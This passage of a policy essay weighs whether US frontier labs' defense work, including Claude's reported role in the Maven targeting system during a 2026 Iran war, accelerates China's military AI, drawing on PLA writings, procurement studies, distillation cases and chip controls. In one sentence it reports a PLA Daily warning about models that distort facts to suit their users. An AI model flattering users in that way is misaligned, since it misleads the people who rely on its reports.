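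Kania's evidence is partly that PLA academics followed the strategy closely from its inception, and partly what the PLA did next. In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to accelerate military intelligentization, which gave the idea official standing. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had its science and technology arm lead a plan for "frontier innovation", and its equipment department created an expert group on AI. Kania links the PLA's activity more directly to American work in cognitive electronic warfare, in which software learns to jam an enemy's signals, or to get around jamming, as conditions change. She writes that concern over American efforts partly influenced the PLA's interest in this field.

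In *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, Wood (2016) surveyed Chinese writing from closer to the time and also concluded that defense policymakers were reacting to the strategy, but said the question needed a more thorough study of authoritative publications. Two of the less alarmed writers, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, professors at Chinese air force colleges, thought the United States would need a lot of political support to pay for the strategy and would have trouble keeping its edge because technology spreads easily.

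Some of the dates don't fit the argument well. Kania's notes cite a Xinhua report of August 30, 2014, eleven weeks before Hagel's announcement, in which Xi called for the PLA to push ahead with military innovation. American thinking about robotic warfare was already public by then, so Chinese planners may have seen the strategy coming, but Xi's push can't have been a response to the announcement itself. Kania also explains that American officials adopted the Third Offset because China and Russia had built better battle networks and the means to keep US forces at a distance. The precedent is good evidence that the PLA adjusts its priorities in response to American programs, but poor evidence that the American program came first.

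It also involves a much more public signal than a software contract. Hagel announced a strategy for keeping America's lead over its main rivals, and the Pentagon's leaders promoted it publicly for years. The closest equivalent in 2026 is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. The labs supply some of what it requires, but they didn't write it.

The PLA did more than copy what it saw. Wood points out that China often prefers technologies that undercut American strengths, such as missiles that threaten aircraft carriers, and Kania found the same preference in AI. Drone swarms fit this preference because cheap drones could threaten very expensive ships. The state-owned defense conglomerate CETC tested swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones, and a display at China's Military Museum depicted a swarm and crewed planes attacking an aircraft carrier.

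This complicates the search for a reaction to the labs. Someone who looked only for a Chinese version of Maven with a Chinese language model inside would miss other ways the PLA might respond, such as better jamming, decoys that fool target-recognition software, or plans to attack the data centers that run the American models.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The PLA has traditionally drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, but *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) found that this game had influenced its thinking on AI. Chinese officers held high-level seminars on the match, and by early April a leading PLA journal had summarized a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. In August the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo's victory as showing what AI could do for operational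 command and war-gaming, and called for faster progress toward AI-assisted command. Kania later wrote that AlphaGo had also helped spur China's national AI plan of July 2017, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The PLA's reaction to AlphaGo shows that a single impressive result from a private American-owned lab can get the attention of its senior staff within months. This supports the acceleration argument because it suggests that Chinese officers care about what the best labs can do even before it has been proven in war.

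But Google DeepMind's board game match involved no military work, so a policy against defense contracts would not have changed the PLA's response. If a civilian demonstration is enough to prompt Chinese military planners to act, the labs' military contracts speed up China's military AI only if they add to what the planners would learn from public models anyway. The Iran war is the first large case in which the contracts might have done so.

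### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. By March 5 the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying that advanced AI tools could turn work that once took hours or even days into seconds.

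These figures don't show how much of the speed came from AI. Cooper also described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets, American forces managed about half as many without Maven, not a tenth as many. The two comparisons may count different things, but they differ enough that neither should be treated as a measure of what the software added.

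How much Anthropic's Claude added is even harder to determine. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates Claude's integration into Maven to late 2024, after Palantir had already spent years improving the system. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a person familiar with Anthropic's Pentagon work told NBC that Claude mainly helped analysts sort intelligence and did not directly recommend targets. Vision of Humanity similarly reports that Claude put intelligence reports into plain language and that a human officer reviewed Maven's recommendations.

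Both accounts could be true. If Claude condenses a thousand reports into a form that Maven can rank, it affects the target list without recommending any target. But the difference matters a good deal for the acceleration claim, because a frontier lab supplied the most striking part of the system on the Post's account and a faster way to read reports on NBC's.

Chinese readers could follow this dispute in their own press. *从俄乌冲突到美以伊战火,AI军事化何以成为全球新隐忧?* (陈 and 李), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, described Claude as part of Maven and also reported NBC's more modest version. In August, *美AI系统被指致伊朗小学遭袭 日本仍计划引入引争议* (央视新闻, 2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, named Palantir, Anthropic and Claude. The report, published because Japan was considering buying Maven, linked Maven to the strike on a school in Minab that killed at least 175 people, most of them children.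 So Beijing knows that a frontier lab's model was in Maven.

### What PLA writers concluded

PLA commentary on AI grew as the war went on. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, had noticed the rise by April 1 and thought the American operations had probably increased the PLA's interest. Many of the articles they read treated AI as a core part of military operations, and several linked it to observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy.

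The most direct call for speed came on April 23, in a commentary in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the commentary called the war a "turning point" and the first in which AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing the damage. It argued that the war had validated AI's military value and that the PLA needed to turn the technology into combat power quickly. This is the best single piece of evidence so far for critics of the labs, because the PLA's own newspaper cited an American campaign that used a frontier model as a reason to go faster.

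PLA Daily covered the subject again on October 12 in two long articles. The first, by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, appears on the PLA's news site, 中国军网, as *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"). Zhang and Li report that Maven screened more than 1,000 key targets in Iran and cut the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result) to minutes. They say it relies on machine vision and "military large models" to pick out command posts, air defenses and missile launchers. They also say that jamming, camouflage and dense cities make it less accurate, that the classified data it stores in one place is a security risk, and that it can give commanders more information than they can absorb.

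Zhang and Li name Palantir as the builder of Maven, but they don't name Anthropic, OpenAI or any other frontier lab. In the second article, 中国军网's *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI is reshaping the command-support system of modern war"), Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of China's National Defense University name several companies but no frontier labs. They do describe what the labs sell. They write that the US military has moved from single algorithms to a combination of agents, data platforms and large models, and that GenAI.mil supports intelligence analysis and the interpretation of images and video. Those uses are much closer to combat than the travel forms and planning documents that make up much of GenAI.mil's work.

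But Li and Ji give at least as much attention to Ukraine as to the Americans. Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield data system, reportedly helped a team of ten drone operators beat two NATO battalions in an exercise. They also cover Russian, Israeli, British, French, German and Japanese systems. If every American lab had stayed out of defense work, Li and Ji could still have written most of the article and concluded that a modern military has to keep up with AI.

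The broadest survey of PLA writing on the war is Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), by Tye Graham, a researcher and retired US Army officer. In April Xu Fangming of the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued that the war had accelerated a shift from step-by-step, human-led strikes to networks in which AI connects many sensors and weapons. Graham finds that overall the war reinforced ideas the PLA already held. Before the war, for example, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described an architecture much like Maven's, in which drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals feed into a single planning system.

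Several of the lessons have little to do with language models. Kuang Lasheng, another Academy of Military Science researcher, credits the American success to years of spying, mapping and rehearsal, without which the algorithms would have had nothing useful to process. Other writers focus on cheap Iranian drones that used up expensive interceptors. The PLA's public list of five lessons, as The Cipher Brief describes it, includes superior firepower, self-reliance and the danger of an "enemy within".

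Some of what the PLA learned could slow it down. The writers Morris and colleagues read worried that repeated errors would destroy officers' trust in AI advice and undermine command authority. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June PLA Daily called for action against models that distort facts to suit their users. A commander who takes that warning seriously will want more testing before putting a chatbot in a command post.

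### Whether the labs or the war impressed the PLA

A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the labs matter, because the PLA has reacted to American wars for decades, whoever supplied the technology. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, writes that the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed Beijing how obsolete its weapons were, and that the Iraq War a decade later pushed the PLA toward joint commands. Both wars began before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. An air campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day would have alarmed Chinese officers in 2026 even if the Pentagon had planned it with older software. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* adds that the military could use Claude effectively only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, which no lab provided.

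The critic's best reply is that PLA writers were impressed by more than the number of bombs. The April commentary singled out the use of AI across the whole cycle of operations, and language models plausibly contributed a lot to that, because much of the cycle consists of reading reports and drafting plans. The "military large models" in Zhang and Li's article are the kind of technology frontier labs make best. Without the labs, the Pentagon would have had a weaker system, giving the PLA a less persuasive demonstration to study.

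The reply applies only to the part of the demonstration that the labs supplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Iran war brings a Chinese decision-support program forward by twelve months, and that the same war without any frontier model would have done so by nine. The labs' contribution is then three months. Their share should be larger if the Washington Post's account of Claude's role is right, and smaller if NBC's is.

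In its articles, the PLA also seems to be learning from a rival more than fearing it. The writers treat Iran as a free test of ideas they already favored. Such learning still counts as action-reaction if it changes what China builds, but reassurance would do little to slow it.

### Which links the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that Beijing notices Maven and American military AI in general. The evidence that it notices the labs themselves is weaker, because Chinese journalists named Anthropic but the two PLA Daily articles from October did not. There is also some evidence that the labs' work strengthens the American military, though nobody outside the Pentagon can separate Claude's contribution from Palantir's.

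The sources contain much less about intent. Wood cites Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, who dismissed the Third Offset as "Cold War thinking", but the Iran articles are mostly about capability. Li and Ji explicitly call for vigilance only about Japan, which is paying Fujitsu about 100 million yen (less than $1 million) to develop an AI staff officer. They describe far larger American programs without any such warning, so their alarm seems to reflect old enmities more than the power of the software.

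The link to Chinese action remains the weakest of the four. Graham cautions that the articles don't prove that the PLA has changed its doctrine, forces or purchases. PLA theorists also have a reason to cite American successes even if these didn't change their minds, because a rival's success helps justify a program they already wanted. The Iraq War's lessons didn't lead China to reform its theater commands until 2015–16, so the lack of visible change within months of the Iran war is only weak evidence against the argument. The articles also don't show that the labs' work has made Beijing less willing to accept limits on military AI. For now, critics can show that PLA writers have argued for going faster by citing an American campaign in which a frontier model played some part.

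## The case that China's military AI follows its own course

Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in October 2017, over six years before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. PLA Daily repeated the order in April 2026, when it called for turning AI quickly into combat power. China had the goal, the plans and many of the suppliers before the labs took up defense work. People who doubt that the labs' contracts matter therefore argue that the PLA would be buying much the same things today if OpenAI had never signed a defense contract.

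### Intelligentization before the labs' contracts

Chinese planners had been interested in AI for longer than that. China's 2015 defense white paper already described weapons as becoming "intelligent, stealthy and unmanned", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*.

On July 8, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. According to China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030.

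Much of the plan is about civilian matters such as robots, self-driving cars and university courses (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). But it also includes instructions for officials to promote joint military and civilian use of AI platforms. Another passage, quoted in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), calls for AI to support command decisions, defense equipment and "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming).

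Local governments followed, including Tianjin, which drew up its own plan partly to carry out the national one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defense sectors so that each can draw on the other. By November 2017, there was enough Chinese writing on military AI for Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) to cover the PLA's early thinking about AI in war, the prospects for fusion and the uses the PLA had in mind.

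The next defense white paper, in 2019, said intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, took the phrase as a hint that Beijing expected a new form of war. Under the five-year plan for 2021–25, the military was to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, points out in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times at the October 2022 party congress. Takagi also writes that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept, but Kania and CSET both report that it did. By Takagi's count, 132 of the about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 dealt with intelligentization. Forty discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 psychological and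 information warfare, and 10 battlefield awareness.

Google, now a frontier lab, worked for the Pentagon on Project Maven during these years. Its employees protested against the project in 2018, after both the national plan and Xi's speech, so the protest and its publicity can't have prompted either. The American military influenced the early years of China's program more than any lab's contract did, since the PLA was already following the Third Offset Strategy.

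### Why Beijing wanted it

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA had not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Outsiders must infer its motives from speeches, journals and purchases, and three motives come up repeatedly.

One reason is the chance to overtake the United States. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly on the staff of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver passes the leader in a bend. A military that spent decades behind in engines and then in networks might get ahead while the technology of war is changing, because the leader's older equipment loses value.

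Chinese experts were not sure this would work. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They worried about poor military data, weak sensors and testing, communications that might fail in a major war, and AI that commanders could not trust. So fear of falling behind the Americans was already common while the labs still refused or avoided military work.

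Another motive is the PLA's doubt about its own officers. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA has not fought a major war in decades, so few of its commanders have made decisions in combat. This motive would exist even if the United States had no military AI.

The third is Taiwan. To invade or blockade the island, the Chinese navy would have to track other navies' ships and submarines, and software that combines data from many sensors helps with that. Beijing's claim to Taiwan long predates AI, but the forces it expects to face there are largely American.

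Two of these three motives therefore involve the United States. China's military AI program has its own goals and timetable, but Chinese planners measure their progress against the American military and prepare to fight it. In Richardson's terms, h (what pushes China to arm regardless of the other side) is clearly large, but that does not mean that l, China's response to the American level of arms, is small.

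### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best public evidence on what the PLA buys comes from two CSET studies of procurement documents. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. "AI-related" here means that a contract supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so the collection includes drones, simulators, logistics software and data processing as well as language models.

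Of 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more and groups them by self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Known value of contracts | Average known contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
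| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nearly three-quarters of these suppliers are what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company that won 20 contracts, including contracts for a translation system and a decision-support system. Another, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

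But state firms still lead. Of the fifteen organizations that won the most contracts, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. CETC, the conglomerate that tested the drone swarms, won 90 contracts from 155 bids. State firms' average contract was more than four times the size of a nontraditional vendor's. Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong and seven for Tsinghua.

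The three groups won about the same share of the contracts they bid on, between 61 and 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state firms face real competition, at least for these contracts, but they are cautious because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. They also warn that self-reported ownership can hide a company's informal ties to the state. And they can't tell whether Beijing's fusion policy produced this new class of suppliers or whether it developed with China's technology industry anyway.

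PLA purchases of AI were growing at a good pace before the labs did much defense work, and this timing matters more to the acceleration claim than who the suppliers were. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its counts). The value of the contracts rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The Pentagon didn't award OpenAI its contract until June 2025, or Google, xAI and Anthropic theirs until July. Anthropic's deal with Palantir and OpenAI's deal with Anduril came earlier, but still in the last two months of the 2024 period.

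The 2,090 notices that state a value total only $535.5 million over two years. That is less than the $800 million ceiling on the four American lab contracts and a small fraction of China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. The total excludes classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems, so the notices are better evidence of the direction of Chinese procurement than of its size.

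### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on those for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. None was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail.

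The PLA wanted decision-support systems at every level. One was to collect news about world events and predict how they would develop. Another was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also requested software to find camouflaged soldiers, assess bomb damage from drone pictures and help missiles distinguish a target from its background. Other requests were for deepfake generators and detectors, tools to identify psychological weaknesses in a target population, and an "active cyber defense" platform that would lure intruders and trace them to their origin.

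Many of the requests concern the sea and space. The PLA asked for AI to recognize submarines from sonar data, improve torpedo homing, and predict the underwater temperatures that affect how far sound travels. It also asked for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit and detect changes in it, and for tools to identify and jam satellite signals. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is emphasizing AI that would counter American advantages, particularly in ships, submarines and satellites.

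The link to the United States is partly their inference, since sonar software that finds an American submarine can also find a Japanese one. The inference is still reasonable, because American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could decide a war over Taiwan. China's navy would have less reason to want so much of this software if it faced only Taiwan's few submarines.

The requests count against the claim that the PLA ignores what the Americans do. But they are evidence that China reacts to American forces, not to American labs. A submarine threatens an invasion fleet whether or not the Pentagon has a contract with OpenAI, and a chatbot that drafts planning documents does not make the submarine quieter. So the PLA could respond strongly to American hardware and hardly at all to the labs.

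That distinction is clearest for the office work on GenAI.mil. It is much harder to draw for Maven, where a frontier model is part of the system that picks out targets. A Chinese officer planning to hide missile launchers from American targeting software is reacting to American forces and, in part, to whatever a lab contributed to them.

Probasco and colleagues also could not tell from the published requests whether the PLA adopted any of the systems it asked for, or whether those systems worked.

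### Civilian models in Chinese military work

The PLA gets much of its advanced AI from civilian models, including American ones, and the Pentagon plays no part in that. This further supports the argument that China's military AI follows its own course.

PLA Daily published articles on the military uses of ChatGPT in March and April 2023, within five months of its release. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, summarizes them. One article predicted that ChatGPT would help analysts sort through information on the internet in peacetime and assemble battlefield reports in war. OpenAI's rules still prohibited military use at the time. The PLA became interested because of a product that anyone could try, as it had earlier become interested in AlphaGo because of a board game.

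Chinese researchers soon went from writing about such models to adapting them. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and their colleagues took Llama 13B, which Meta had released for others to build on, and trained it further on military material to create ChatBIT, a model for open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from public information). In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) reports that ChatBIT did better than Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, in the developers' own tests. Engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan how a fighter should jam enemy radar. The jamming strategies scored about 25 to 31 percent better in their simulation.

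Meta's license for Llama prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this. In June 2024, PLA researchers published the ChatBIT study, in which they used Llama for military purposes. Meta did not open Llama to American defense work until that November.

Closed models such as GPT and Claude are harder to copy because their developers don't release them for download. Researchers can get around this by distillation, which means sending a strong "teacher" model many questions or documents and training a smaller "student" model to imitate its answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that too. The student will usually be less capable overall, but it can come close on a narrow task, and it runs on the researchers' own computers.

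PLA Unit 96941's work shows why training a domestic model on a foreign model's output suits a military. The unit's researchers wanted AI to summarize software code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, trained a domestic model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely inside Chinese military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

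At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that includes this case. AsiaOne ran the story as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In another case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that could monitor social media. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Beijing rejects American complaints about distillation and accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism".

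Reuters drew on work by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, who analyzed over 60 of the papers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes further papers by PLA-linked researchers on attacking closed models and on removing the watermarks that would reveal where a student model came from. Several of Cheung's footnotes don't match the papers described, so the details of individual cases should be treated with some caution, but Reuters checked the literature itself and added about two dozen cases.

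Not all of the 80 papers and patents describe copying American models. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and some of the military examples in the Reuters story, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, don't mention an American model. Cheung calls the role of distilled Western models important but "not decisive". In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese labs.

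That progress gives the PLA a domestic supply of AI models. Some of the requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 already called for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded in 2023. Haver writes that the PLA and the defense industry have very likely also used models from other Chinese developers, including Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud.

American labs may therefore have sped up China's military AI through their civilian models rather than their defense work. Chinese researchers could have distilled those models even if OpenAI and Anthropic had refused every Pentagon contract. The contracts could add to this only by paying for better models to copy, and they cover only a small part of what the labs spend. A lab that wanted to slow the PLA down might achieve more by detecting mass copying of its outputs than by turning down Pentagon contracts.

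### Whether an independent program can still speed up

The labs' contracts could still have an effect, since a rival can speed up a program that it did not start. American scientists, for example, had been working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since the Second World War, but President Truman ordered the program to go ahead in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The argument that China follows its own course therefore explains why China has a military AI program much better than it explains how fast the program is moving. The 2017 plan refutes the claim that American labs started the race, but it can't show whether they are now making the PLA move faster.

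The CSET studies have a similar limit. Their data end in December 2024, before most of the supposed cause had happened, so they cannot show whether China reacted to the four lab contracts of mid-2025, the classified-network agreements of May 2026 or the use of Claude in Iran. They do provide a baseline. If notices kept growing by about 20 percent a year, there would be around 1,500 between May and December 2025 and 1,800 in the same months of 2026. Totals near these would look like a rapid buildup but would not support the claim that the contracts sped anything up. However, a growth rate from just two periods is a weak basis for a forecast, and the PLA could also react by changing what it buys without buying more.

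Some evidence also suggests that the PLA was watching how Americans used this kind of AI before the big contracts. Haver found PLA researchers analyzing American efforts to apply generative AI to intelligence work, probably to adopt what worked. One 2024 conference paper, written more than a year before American forces captured Maduro, examined how generative AI could support the intelligence side of American "decapitation" operations. If researchers were studying small trials that closely, they are unlikely to have ignored a system that runs across the Pentagon's classified networks. But this evidence doesn't show that the PLA changed its own programs in response.

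### Signs from 2025 and 2026

The evidence from after 2024 consists of individual cases. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. DeepSeek's release of R1, its most capable model yet, in January 2025 explains this more simply than a reaction to the defense partnerships that the first American labs had announced shortly before. The PLA had been asking for DeepSeek models before R1's release, and Chinese companies and local governments were rushing to use R1 as well. Part of Haver's evidence on how the PLA uses the models is a defense contractor's claim to have supplied one for open-source intelligence, and contractors have reason to exaggerate.

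CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek (CNAS, 2026). In early 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science published a study in which they used distillation to fit a target-recognition model onto battlefield hardware and tested it in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The requests from 2023 and 2024 already clearly show work on influencing opinion in Taiwan and finding targets at sea. Both projects continue that work, so it looks like the PLA would have pursued them anyway.

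The papers may also be too early to show any effect of the labs' contracts. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between a Chinese military experiment and its publication. Even if the experiments took no time, work that began right after the mid-2025 contracts would mostly be published between mid-2026 and mid-2027. Most of the papers available by late 2026 describe projects that PLA researchers chose before the labs' main contracts existed.

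## The case that chips and civilian models worry Beijing more than defense contracts

Some people who doubt the acceleration claim point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT both caught the PLA's attention, though neither was a military product. They agree that Beijing reacts to the United States, but mainly, they think, to its lead in civilian AI and its efforts to keep China behind. On this view, a lab that refused all military work would still look threatening, because it would still be training models China can't match and might still be lobbying to preserve that lead.

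### Chip controls and the Chinese countermeasures

Chip controls are US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. In October 2022, the Biden administration extended the limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines to all of China, two years before most of the labs took up defense work.

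| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Countrywide controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands, at American urging, restricts more chipmaking machines | Export licenses for gallium and germanium, announced in July |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering chips Nvidia had designed to fit the old limits | Export licenses for graphite, three days later |
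| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; about 140 more companies blacklisted | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, one day later |
| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Xi Jinping urges the Politburo to close the gap in core technologies |
| July 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales again | Regulators question Nvidia about backdoors and discourage purchases |
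| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Broad rare earth controls in October; both sides suspend these steps in November |
| January 2026 | A rule allows sales of the stronger H200 chip, with conditions | No H200 deliveries by late May |

In October 2023 and December 2024, Beijing imposed export controls of its own so soon after new US chip controls that there is little doubt it was responding to them. Nothing in the record of the labs' defense contracts shows as clear a link. The link is weaker in other rows of the table. Xi's speech, for instance, may have had little to do with the H20.

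Spending on domestic chips is also harder to attribute to export controls. In May 2024 Beijing put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into the third phase of its national chip fund, but the first phase dates from 2014. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of tighter controls, uses this history to argue that the controls didn't cause China's drive for its own chips. As with the argument about intelligentization, the controls may still have sped up a program that already existed.

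Washington then loosened some of its limits on chip sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reports that after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump let the company sell to China again in July 2025 on condition that the government got a share of the revenue. The administration also revoked a Biden rule on chip sales to other countries, and some American companies concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating abroad. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, calls the policy "incoherent".

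The January 2026 rule required H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and again gave Washington a share of the sales. About ten Chinese companies got approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan analysts put more blame on the American conditions, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. They doubt China will build critical computing infrastructure on suppliers it considers insecure.

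Reopening H20 chip sales to China was roughly the kind of concession a spiral theorist would have recommended, but it did little to reassure Beijing. Washington had closed and reopened the trade within about three months, so Chinese planners had good reason to expect another reversal. This suggests that a lab's withdrawal from defense work would probably not calm them either, since it would be worth less to China than 750,000 chips and about as easy to reverse.

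China proposed export controls of its own on October 16, 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 AI-related additions. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defense. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces.

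The evidence that this draft is another countermeasure, like those in the table, is weak. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as routine and aimed at no particular country. The draft also came while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). China may have proposed the controls simply because it now has AI technology worth protecting.

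### How high and how costly the responses were

Xi admitted to the Politburo in April 2025 that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies" and had to "face up to the gap" (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The commerce ministry has restricted minerals at some cost to Chinese exporters, and the state has put tens of billions of dollars into chips. Going without the H200 is also expensive. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

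The known public responses to the labs' defense work came from lower-level officials and required almost nothing of Beijing. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defense ministry spokesman called for human control over weapons when a reporter asked in March 2026 about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. Beijing can punish American military suppliers. In December 2025 it sanctioned 20 defense companies and ten executives, including Anduril's founder, but it did so over arms sales to Taiwan.

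By August 2026 Chinese officials were drawing up possible measures against American AI companies, including sanctions and a place on a restricted list. Even these were tied to trade, since Beijing was preparing them in case Washington took action against Chinese AI companies, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a fuller summary of the same report, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, and that China's commerce ministry had promised to respond with "all necessary measures".

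This evidence makes a decent case that Beijing minds the chip controls more. But the comparison is lopsided, because the controls hurt Chinese companies directly and a government that wants them lifted has good reason to retaliate publicly. A military worried about Maven has no such reason, and would start a program or move up a deadline, probably without announcing it. So the record shows which American policies Beijing most wants reversed, but offers much less evidence of what PLA planners fear.

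### Mythos and civilian capability as a threat

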